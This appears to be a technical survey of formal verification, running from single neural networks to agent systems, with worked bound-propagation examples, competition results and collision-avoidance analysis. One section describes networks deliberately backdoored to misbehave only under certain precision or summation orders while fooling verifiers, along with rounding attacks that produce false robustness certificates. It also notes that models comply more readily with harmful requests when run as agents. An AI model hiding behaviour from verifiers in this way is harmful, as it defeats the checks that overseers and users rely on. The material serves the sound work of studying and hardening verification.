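# Verifying Neural Network Components and Verifying the Agent Systems Built Around Them

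## Components, agent systems and the properties each is checked for

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or other engineered system has a stated property. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon have used it on their own hardware and software. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A newer and harder target is the agent, a program in which a language model picks actions, such as sending an email or moving money, and other software carries them out. Verification tools can already prove useful facts about some networks. Whether those facts are relevant to an agent that contains the network depends on how the agent's parts fit together.

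### Proofs, tests and specifications

A test runs a system on some cases, while a proof shows that a property holds for every case in a stated range, including those nobody thought to try. As Wing (2020) explains in *Trustworthy AI*, a proof over all inputs removes the need to try them one at a time, which would be impossible for an infinite range. When the property fails, a verification tool can often return a counterexample, a specific input or run that violates the property, which gives engineers a concrete failure to fix.

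*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to such a proof: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. The proof therefore concerns a mathematical description of the system working inside a mathematical description of its surroundings. For a device driver, the surroundings are the operating system. For a self-driving car, they include roads, traffic and pedestrians, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a city at rush hour. If something happens in the street that the environment model leaves out, the proof is still correct but does not apply.

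The property is also called a specification, a precise statement in mathematics or logic of what the system should do. Whoever writes it may write down the wrong thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore separates specifying the behaviour, validating that people want it, designing and building the system, and verifying that the result meets the specification. A proof does only the last of these, so it is worth little if the specification is wrong. Wrong specifications are a practical risk. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

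Verifiers can also be wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions: a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Safety depends mainly on soundness. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, though useless, while an unsound one can issue a certificate (a proof, produced by a tool, that a stated property holds for a stated model) for something false. The paper's main point is that most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, whereas the network running on a chip rounds its numbers and is, strictly speaking, a different function. A claim of soundness therefore always concerns a particular object, and one has to check whether that object is the formula or the network as it runs.

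### Components, loops and contracts

A component is one part of a system, with its own inputs and outputs. Neural networks, controllers, payment tools and single calls to a language model are all components. An agent system is a program in which one or more models repeatedly choose actions, with tools, memory, checks and an environment around them.

*Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes how an agent usually works. A control program, the harness, gives the language model the task and the history of earlier tool calls and their results. The model outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the history, and repeats the process. How much harm a bad step can do depends on the tools, permissions and other systems within the agent's reach, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)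 calls the action space.

An agent system is thus a closed loop, in which its outputs change the inputs it will receive next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats this as the feature that separates agents from single model calls and from fixed scripts. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives examples of both open and closed loops. A network that decides loan applications works in an open loop, since its decisions don't affect its later inputs. A network that detects obstacles for a car's automatic brakes works in a closed loop, because its output affects the braking, which changes the car's position and therefore the next camera image.

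Evidence about a model tested on its own may not apply when the model runs inside an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that language models often comply with harmful requests more readily when they run as agents than when they run as chatbots. A safe agent therefore needs safely designed prompts, tools and environment as well as a safe model.

Engineers need a way to record how components depend on one another. A contract does this for one component by stating an assumption, which is a condition the rest of the system must meet, and a guarantee, which is a property the component satisfies when the assumption holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses such contracts for systems that contain neural networks. Discharging an assumption means showing that the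 rest of the system meets it.

### An agent that pays refunds

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A small neural network, the input classifier, first labels each customer message as either an ordinary refund request or something for a member of staff. Ordinary requests go to a language model, which can look up the shop's records and eventually proposes a payment, specifying the amount, the account, and the purchase it relates to. A second model call checks the proposal against the shop's refund policy and approves or rejects it. If the proposal is approved, a payment tool, which is conventional software with no machine learning, sends the money. The result is added to the agent's history, and the agent continues or stops.

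The owner wants no wrong payments. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong person, is for the wrong amount, or covers a purchase that the policy excludes or the shop has already refunded. The properties that could be established for the separate parts are rather different.

| Part | What someone could prove or measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The label stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given message | Whether the label was right in the first place |
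| Model that proposes a payment | A small program around the call rejects every output that is not a well-formed payment instruction; testers can measure how often proposals are wrong | Whether the shop owes the money |
| Model call that reviews | Testers can measure how often it approves wrong proposals from a test set | Whether proposals in daily use resemble the test set |
| Payment tool | It pays exactly the amount and the account in the instruction, and never executes one instruction twice | Whether the instruction should have existed |

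Suppose all of this holds. A customer has already received a refund by telephone, which the clerk recorded in a different system. The customer then writes to the agent and asks for the refund again in ordinary words. The classifier's label is stable and correct. The proposing model finds no earlier refund in the records it can access, so it proposes refunding the full price. The reviewing call uses the same records and approves the proposal. The payment tool sends the approved amount to the approved account once. The shop has now paid the refund twice, even though every proof about the individual components is still true.

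### How component properties differ from system properties

The classifier's property in the table is local robustness, which researchers have studied more than almost any other property of networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines it for a given input x as the requirement that argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x) for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here f(x) is a list of scores, one per label, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. The distance between the two inputs is ‖x₀ − x‖, and ε is the largest distance the property covers. Under the paper's distance measure, a distance of at most ε means that no single number in the input changes by more than ε.

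That formula does not include time and covers only one evaluation of the network, whereas the owner's wish covers every step of every run. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, each paired with the state just before it. They define a safety property as a formula about the whole sequence, written in temporal logic, which has operators for ideas such as "always" and "eventually". Some rules, such as "authenticate before reading the data", make sense only for a sequence, because whether reading the data is harmful depends on what came earlier. Similarly, it may be right to refund half the price of a damaged item or the full price of a returned one, but it is wrong to do both for one purchase. Even an accurate check on each individual payment will miss this unless it has access to the history. For the braking system, Seshia and colleagues write the system's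 property without referring to the network, as G[moving ⇒ dist > Δ], which means that whenever the car is moving, its distance from any object exceeds a minimum Δ.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) classes local robustness as a geometric property, one that depends on where inputs lie and not on what they represent. Distance is a tolerable stand-in for meaning in photographs, because a tiny change to the pixels rarely changes what the picture shows. It works poorly for messages and payments. "The parcel has now arrived" and "the parcel has not arrived" differ by a single letter but call for opposite decisions, while a long letter and a one-line demand may ask for the same refund with hardly a word in common. A proof can also cover points that correspond to no real input. The paper gives the example of a yes-or-no input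 coded as 0 and 1. Handling the two values separately takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so the usual practice is to verify the whole interval between them, including meaningless values like 0.97.

The formula compares the network's answer on one input with its answers on nearby inputs, so a classifier that gives every message the same label is perfectly robust. Whether stability is desirable also depends on the job. Wing notes that a network identifying cars on the road should ignore a dent in the door, but a network doing quality control in a car factory should not. Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that mistaking a green traffic light for yellow may be tolerable, while mistaking red for green is not. Seshia and colleagues propose replacing the raw distance with a semantic one, which would compare scenes (which cars and pedestrians are present, and where) instead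 of pixels, but they acknowledge that much work remains to define such a space properly. For refund requests, the space would have to reflect who is owed what, and determining that is most of the original problem.

The last difference is where the inputs come from. For a robustness proof, a person fixes the input set in advance by choosing a message and a distance. In an agent system, other components produce the inputs, so the reviewing call receives whatever the proposing model writes. If the shop replaces the proposing model with a newer one, the reviewer's inputs change even though the reviewer has not, and its error rate was measured on a mix of proposals it no longer receives. Wing argues that any verification of a learned model should state its data explicitly, as D, M ⊨ P (given data D, model M has property P), where D includes data the model has not yet been given. Wing then asks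 how anyone can trust the description of D. That question is harder to answer for an agent, because D partly consists of other components' output, including their errors.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that errors can spread from one agent to another and that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, though they found little evidence so far from deployed systems. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It would therefore not be unusual for an organization to use closely related models to propose work and review it.

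### What has to hold between the components

Wing asks how a property that someone has verified for a component can "lift" to the system. Cordeiro and colleagues give this question a precise form for a program that contains one network. They split the proof into three claims:

1. Ξ(f): the network f has some network property Ξ, such as robustness.
2. For every network g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e): any network with that property, together with the step e that turns real objects into numbers and the step u that turns numbers back into answers, has a property Φ that makes sense in the real problem.
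3. For every such solution h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)): any solution with property Φ, placed inside the larger program s, gives the program the property Ψ that people wanted.

Network verifiers work on claim 1. For the shop's classifier, claim 2 would be that a property proved for nearby numbers also holds for messages with the same meaning, which is doubtful for the reasons above. Claim 3 would be that labelling messages correctly prevents wrong payments, which is false because the classifier never checks whether the shop owes the money. Proving that there are no wrong payments also requires contracts for the proposing model, the reviewer, the payment tool and the records. In the double refund, the missing contract was an assumption that the records were complete. Nobody had shown that it held, because nobody had written it down.

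It seems that both the components and the whole system need specifications, along with a way to connect the two. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues recommended roughly that only the whole system be specified. They argued that a formal specification of a learned component is hard and perhaps impossible to write, and may be unnecessary if one can state precisely what the entire system must do. This is persuasive for a requirement such as a minimum distance between a car and an obstacle. It is less persuasive for refunds, because whether a refund is wrong depends on a policy in ordinary language and on facts such as whether a parcel arrived. In the later paper on specifications, Seshia and colleagues also accept that large systems must be verified piece by piece, and that this is difficult without contracts for the pieces.

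Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check on an agent can suffice, because the facts that different checks need become available at different times. The shop can compare a request with its policy immediately, but it cannot know whether an earlier refund exists until it has looked. The paper proposes a chain of checks in which each check's guarantee, expressed as a probability, meets the assumption of the next.

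Proofs about individual components combine into a proof about the whole system only if the assumptions connecting them hold. At each hand-over between components, one can ask which assumption links one guarantee to the next, who checked it, and what happens if it is false. Few people can answer these questions for real agents. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks, and Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they examined.

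Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each covers something the others leave out. Proofs about single networks are the most certain statements available about a learned component, and attacks on deployed networks test whether those statements hold under rounding and on real hardware. Work on aircraft collision avoidance covers feedback, where a network's advice changes its next input. Assume-guarantee proofs cover the connections between components by combining their contracts. A language model usually has no contract to prove, only a measured error rate, but Markov chains (models of states with fixed transition probabilities) can turn such rates into a probability for a whole run. Another line of work proves that the surrounding workflow rules out certain outcomes whatever the model produces. All of this work depends on assumptions about how failures coincide and what an agent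 does after a check blocks it, and only experiments can test those assumptions. Failures in verified software and deployed agents reveal further assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

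## Proofs about a single network, and tests of those proofs on deployed networks

The refund shop's input classifier gives every message a score for each of its two labels. Verification tools work with the gap between the scores, known as the margin. If a network f gives an input x* the label y, its margin at any input x is

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{i ≠ y} f_i(x).

Local robustness at x* then means that m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε. Apart from ties, this is equivalent to the earlier definition, but it lets us check one number, the smallest margin in the region, instead of comparing labels.

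That number is hard to find exactly. In most of the networks that verifiers can handle, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Each ReLU is therefore in one of two states, and k of them allow up to 2^k combinations. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that verification is NP-complete, or roughly as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Existing verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. A bound above zero completes the proof, but the network may still be robust if the bound is below zero, because the bound may be loose.

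### How a verifier computes a lower bound

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit, starting with the inputs, each of which lies within ε of its value in x*. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower limits of the inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of those with negative weights, and the upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the margin.

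Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, and f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1).

1. The first sum, x + 2, lies between 1 and 3, and the second, x + 1, lies between 0 and 2.
2. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. The smallest difference these limits allow is 1 − 2 = −1.

The true value is 1 for every x in the range, because (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1. The interval method treats the two terms as if they varied separately. The first term equals 1 only when x = −1, and the second equals 2 only when x = 1, so no single input produces 1 − 2 = −1. This loss of information is called the dependency problem, and it gets worse with every layer.

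Linear bound propagation avoids much of the loss by keeping each bound as a formula in the input. In the example both ReLUs always pass on their inputs, so the method can replace them with x + 2 and x + 1. The x cancels and the bound is exactly 1. A verifier needs an approximation only for an undecided ReLU, one whose input z can have either sign. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

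The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Suppose x now lies between −3 and 1, which leaves both ReLUs undecided. The formula gives ReLU(x + 2) ≥ α(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 1) ≤ (x + 3)/2, so f(x) ≥ α(x + 2) − (x + 3)/2. The lowest value of this bound is −2 when α = 0, −1 when α = 1, and −½ when α = ½. No α gives a better result than −½, although the true minimum of f is 0. The verifier α-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks.

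Branch and bound closes such gaps by dividing the problem into cases. Suppose someone has to prove that f never falls below −¼, which the linear bound cannot show. The verifier splits on whether x + 1 is negative:

- If x ≥ −1, both ReLUs pass on their inputs and f = 1.
- If x < −1, the second ReLU outputs 0. The first never outputs less than 0, so f ≥ 0.

The smaller of the two results is 0, which completes the proof. In a real network, the verifier usually splits on a neuron deep inside, and it must also use each case's condition to tighten the linear bounds. β-CROWN, an extension of the same method, does this efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs). If a case is still unsettled, the verifier splits it again, and the number of cases can double each time.

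Interval and linear bounds are sound for the real-number formula but incomplete, since they leave many true properties unproved. Branch and bound is both sound and complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time. In principle, the same is true of methods that translate the whole network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. In practice, even a complete method returns "unknown" when it reaches its time limit. A program that searches for counterexamples and declares the network robust whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because it can never find a counterexample that does not exist. It isn't sound, because it may miss a real counterexample and declare a network robust when it is not.

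Randomized smoothing, a statistical alternative, adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the most common label has a probability of at least p > ½, then no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) in straight-line distance can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that distance is about 1.16. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks far too large for bound propagation. But p is estimated from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate also applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network, and each answer may take thousands of runs.

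### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on common problems since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 16 regular benchmarks and 9 additional ones, which the organizers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then received a score of 100, and the others received a proportion of that.

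The regular benchmarks produced these results:

| Tool | Score (maximum 1,600) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict check | The same, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
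| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

The winner combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design. SobolBox mainly samples inputs and looks for violations near the extremes. Its developer describes its "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound, and the last column suggests how misleading that confidence can be.

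The two right-hand columns differ because the organizers scored everything twice, once requiring an exact violation of the property and once allowing an error of one millionth. When they reran the network to check a counterexample, the output sometimes no longer violated the property, which had not happened in earlier years. Their hardware rounded differently from the hardware on which the tool had found the counterexample.

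The choice of check greatly affected some tools' results. On a benchmark of 200 image-classification problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. NNV was not penalized under the strict check and came first on that benchmark, but it came last under the tolerant check, which counted 19 of its answers as wrong. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contained 50 properties, all false by design, with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, which earned points under the strict check and penalties under the tolerant one. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the benchmark.

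*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next contest, held in July 2026 with 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a new verifier that a team at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came second. PyRAT came third, NeuralSAT fourth, NNV fifth and CORA sixth.

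In 2026 the organizers also changed the rule for counterexamples, requiring the input to meet its constraints exactly. They explain that a tolerance on the input enlarges the region, so one tool can be right that the original property holds while another is right that the relaxed one fails. They also fixed the software versions used for checking. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample could not be used to penalize a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and accept that borderline cases may still depend on the software and hardware.

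A verifier is a large program that may contain bugs. One benchmark tests for them by turning logic puzzles with known answers into networks. An input that violates the property exists only if the puzzle has a solution. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly in 2025, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. Tests like this catch some errors, but it would be safer if each tool output its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check. Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, users usually have to trust the tool that issued their certificate.

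### What the certified networks look like

The largest network in 2025 was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers set by training) and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of its 18 properties and found a counterexample to the other. These results don't show that verification has reached the scale of serious applications, because parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. The number of ReLUs that the input region leaves undecided matters more, and a small region leaves few. Some of the 18 properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Similarly, a benchmark of indoor robot vision has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

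Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLUs. The 2025 benchmark for them has two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its designers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component, layer normalization, with a simpler one. The networks correctly classify only about 60% of a standard set of small photographs. The property to be proved allows each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range, about the smallest change a digital image can show. The designers left out problems that were easy to prove or refute, and α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200. A separate image-generation benchmark contains networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of them vision transformers,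 but allows only five input values to vary.

Networks can be trained to be easier to certify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen contributed image classifiers trained with recent methods for doing this. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that a verifier can prove robust. With changes of up to 2/255 allowed, one network labelled 83.54% of the photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%. With changes of up to 8/255, the same design had figures of 57.19% and 35.49%. A wider version at 2/255 labelled more photographs correctly (85.37%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the checks for that version, and some of those images may well be robust. Across six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000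 seconds each, and these unfinished checks used about five weeks of computing time in total.

No benchmark in the 2025 competition contained a model that writes text. The closest was a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, which has much in common with the shop's input classifier. One version learned to recognize when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and another to recognize medical questions. Its designers suggest that such a network could screen messages before they reach a larger model.

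The proof covers only the last step of that process. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers made variants of every sentence by changing letters and words and by having another language model paraphrase it. They then computed the smallest box containing the resulting lists of numbers and checked whether the classifier gives the correct label everywhere inside it. Of 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN proved that 433 had this property and found counterexamples in the other 647. Neither result applies directly to messages. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A real customer may also phrase the request in a way that nobody generated, which puts it outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The shop would need a separate argument that its customers' rewordings fall inside the box, which no network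 verifier provides.

A database benchmark is more informative about systems built from several parts. It includes a learned index, which predicts where a record is stored. The original design was a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction determined which of several others ran next. The benchmark's designers called this switch "inconvenient/unsupported to verify", so they trained one larger network to do the whole job and used that in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved every property in the benchmark, but its proofs for the learned index apply to the substitute network. The 2026 competition introduced a specification format that can describe several networks in one property, yet the benchmark's description still reports the same substitution. Agents routinely use a model's output to choose which component to run next, as the original index did before the designers replaced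 it for verification.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The hardware trouble in the 2025 competition arose because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Szász and colleagues show that the order of operations can therefore change a result. Worked out from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, although both equal 1 in exact arithmetic. Precision can also change a result, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

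A neural network mostly adds up long lists of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once (the batch size). On parallel hardware, it may also vary from one run to the next. One network file can therefore correspond to many slightly different functions. Szász and colleagues write the set of outputs that an input x can produce in a deployment environment E as r(x; θ, E), where θ stands for the network's parameters. A proof about the deployed network would have to show that the margin stays non-negative for every member of that set, not only for the exact result f(x).

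Many verifiers round lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the interval they compute always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough if an environment allows additions in any order, because for some inputs the interval computed in one order excludes an output that another order produces. Linear bounds have the same defect, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help either, unless the deployed network also uses it.

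One of their sums shows this. Let ω be the number at which adding 1 stops having any effect, which is 2^53 in double precision. The sum consists of 512 copies of 2/512, then ω, then −ω. Added from left to right, the small terms reach 2, ω + 2 can be stored exactly, and the result is 2. A verifier that follows this order gets an interval containing only 2, which is also the correct answer in exact arithmetic. But if ω comes early, every small term added to it afterwards is lost to rounding, and the result is 0.

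The researchers used sums like this to build networks that behave differently in different environments. They started with an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and added a small unit whose result depended on precision or on the order of addition. Depending on that result, the unit either had no effect on the classifier's predictions or changed them. They then ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes, and ran eight well-known verifiers on all the networks.

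| What the added unit detects | Where the network misbehaved | Verifiers misled |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | At whichever precision the researchers had chosen | All eight |
| Order of addition, easy for verifiers | Five of the eight environments | None |
| Order of addition, the sum described above | One of the eight environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN |
| Order of addition, hardest for verifiers | None of the eight environments | All eight |

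A network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly when it behaved normally and 0.11% when the hidden behaviour took over. On the same GPU and with the same library, one of the networks scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. An engineer might change the batch size to save money without realising that this could invalidate a proof.

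Four of the verifiers withstood the third network, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, perhaps because the verifiers' intervals were wider than necessary. The fourth network never misbehaved in any environment the team tried, so one could object that the verifiers were right about it in practice. The reply is that hardly anyone can list all the orders a complex system might use, and a verifier presented as sound should cover them all. This seems a fair criticism of the soundness claim, but it gives little indication of how often such an order would occur.

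All these networks were deliberately sabotaged, and an honestly trained one would not contain a unit that tests the order of addition. The threat is realistic mainly when a network comes from someone else. If the refund shop bought its classifier from an outside supplier and relied on a verifier's approval, the supplier could have hidden almost any behaviour from the verifier.

### Wrong certificates for ordinary networks

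*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed earlier that networks that have not been tampered with are also vulnerable. Jia and Rinard trained two small image classifiers with a standard method for robustness and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. Their attack changed only the inputs. They first dimmed a photograph until it only just passed the robustness check, so that a brightness change of about one part in ten million would have altered the result. Next they used the verifier to find the image in the surrounding region whose margin was closest to zero. Finally they made tiny random changes to that image, staying inside the region, until rounding errors changed the network's classification.

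Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two data sets, with five ways of computing the same network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the running network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled out any such image. The Winograd method, the fastest and least accurate of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82. Jia and Rinard deliberately searched for images at the very edge of robustness, so these results don't estimate how often certificates are wrong in ordinary use. But many of their unsuccessful attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time, so an attacker who allowed more time might have succeeded more often.

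CROWN, a looser, incomplete verifier, did better on the dimmed digit images by certifying none of them, while still certifying 29 of the 32 originals. The slack in its bounds happened to absorb the rounding errors. But Jia and Rinard misled CROWN too when they could design the network as well as the input.

Rounding therefore matters for an honest network only on inputs where the margin is already close to zero, and most inputs have much larger margins, but it can matter for a sabotaged network on any input. In both cases, the certificate is valid only if the running network computes what the verifier analysed, or something close enough. The people who run the network are best placed to check this, but they may not know that the certificate depends on their choice of library or batch size.

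### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying robustness for ε = 0.1 and relying on it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee robustness. An attacker who controls the network can multiply its scores until a rounding error looks like a confident decision. A margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error would work, but calculating that error requires knowing exactly how the deployed network performs its arithmetic.

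Exact arithmetic would remove the problem if both the verifier and the deployed network used it. Jia and Rinard expected this to be too slow and knew of no deep-learning library that could run a network in exact arithmetic.

A more practical route is to restrict the network's values and weights to coarse steps. Suppose every value passed between neurons is a multiple of some number s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Then each exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the worst possible error, the computer can round each result to the nearest multiple and recover the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. Binarized networks, whose weights or internal values are all +1 or −1, are the extreme case, and Jia and Rinard describe their verification as both sound and complete. These restrictions may reduce accuracy. Among the traffic-sign networks in the 2025 competition,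 the only one with purely binary parameters recognized 81.54% of German signs, against 96.45% for the best of the others, though it also used smaller images. Exact verification can also show that a network fails the properties being checked. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of 45 properties and proved none.

The last option is to fix the environment and verify the network for that environment alone. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds hold for a deployed network if it always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result. They suspect this problem is NP-hard and show that obvious shortcuts, such as adding the largest numbers first, can fail. A fixed order may rule out some of the parallel processing that makes networks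 fast. It also ties the certificate to one configuration, so a new processor, an updated library or a different batch size may require a new proof. Jia and Rinard recommend at least stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

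## Proofs about a network in a control loop: aircraft collision avoidance

A network that steers an aircraft runs once every second, so a certificate for one evaluation covers only a moment of the flight. Researchers have studied this problem closely in ACAS Xu, a system designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers later proposed replacing the table with neural networks about a thousandth of its size.

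These networks became a standard test for verification tools, but most of that work analysed single evaluations of a network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They found situations in which an aircraft following the networks' advice comes dangerously close to another.

### The networks and a property of one call

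Once a second, the system receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and both speeds. It also receives the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It then issues one of five advisories: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed.

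There are 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds) has its own network. An advisory therefore affects the next decision both by changing how the aircraft moves and by helping to select the next network.

A typical property of one call, known as φ₃, requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Network verifiers can prove properties like this for every input in the stated range. But φ₃ doesn't imply that the aircraft stay apart. The turn may come too late for a slow aircraft, and a later call may reverse it. The property also doesn't cover intruders that approach from the side or from behind.

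### Searching backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran count a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation, which aviation regulators call a near mid-air collision. Their method starts from these states and works backwards:

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells. The first attempt used cells of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in each aircraft's speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. With five possible previous advisories, and two cases for whether the aircraft are level or closing vertically, this gave 1,267,200 cells.
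2. Take one cell and the advisory that led to it. For a fixed turn rate, the equations of motion can run in reverse, so they give exactly the set of states one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on each rounded state. Five networks are candidates, one for each advisory that might have come before. Keep only the states for which a candidate issues the advisory assumed in step 2, because the others could not have led to this cell.
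4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the cell is unreachable. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.
5. Replay that start without rounding. If the aircraft still come too close, the original networks have failed. Otherwise, make the cells smaller and search again.

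Rounding makes this a finite task because all the states in a grid cell give the network the same input, so one run of the network covers the whole cell. The method does not depend on a network's internal calculations, so it works for networks of any size or design. It needs a small number of inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of cells.

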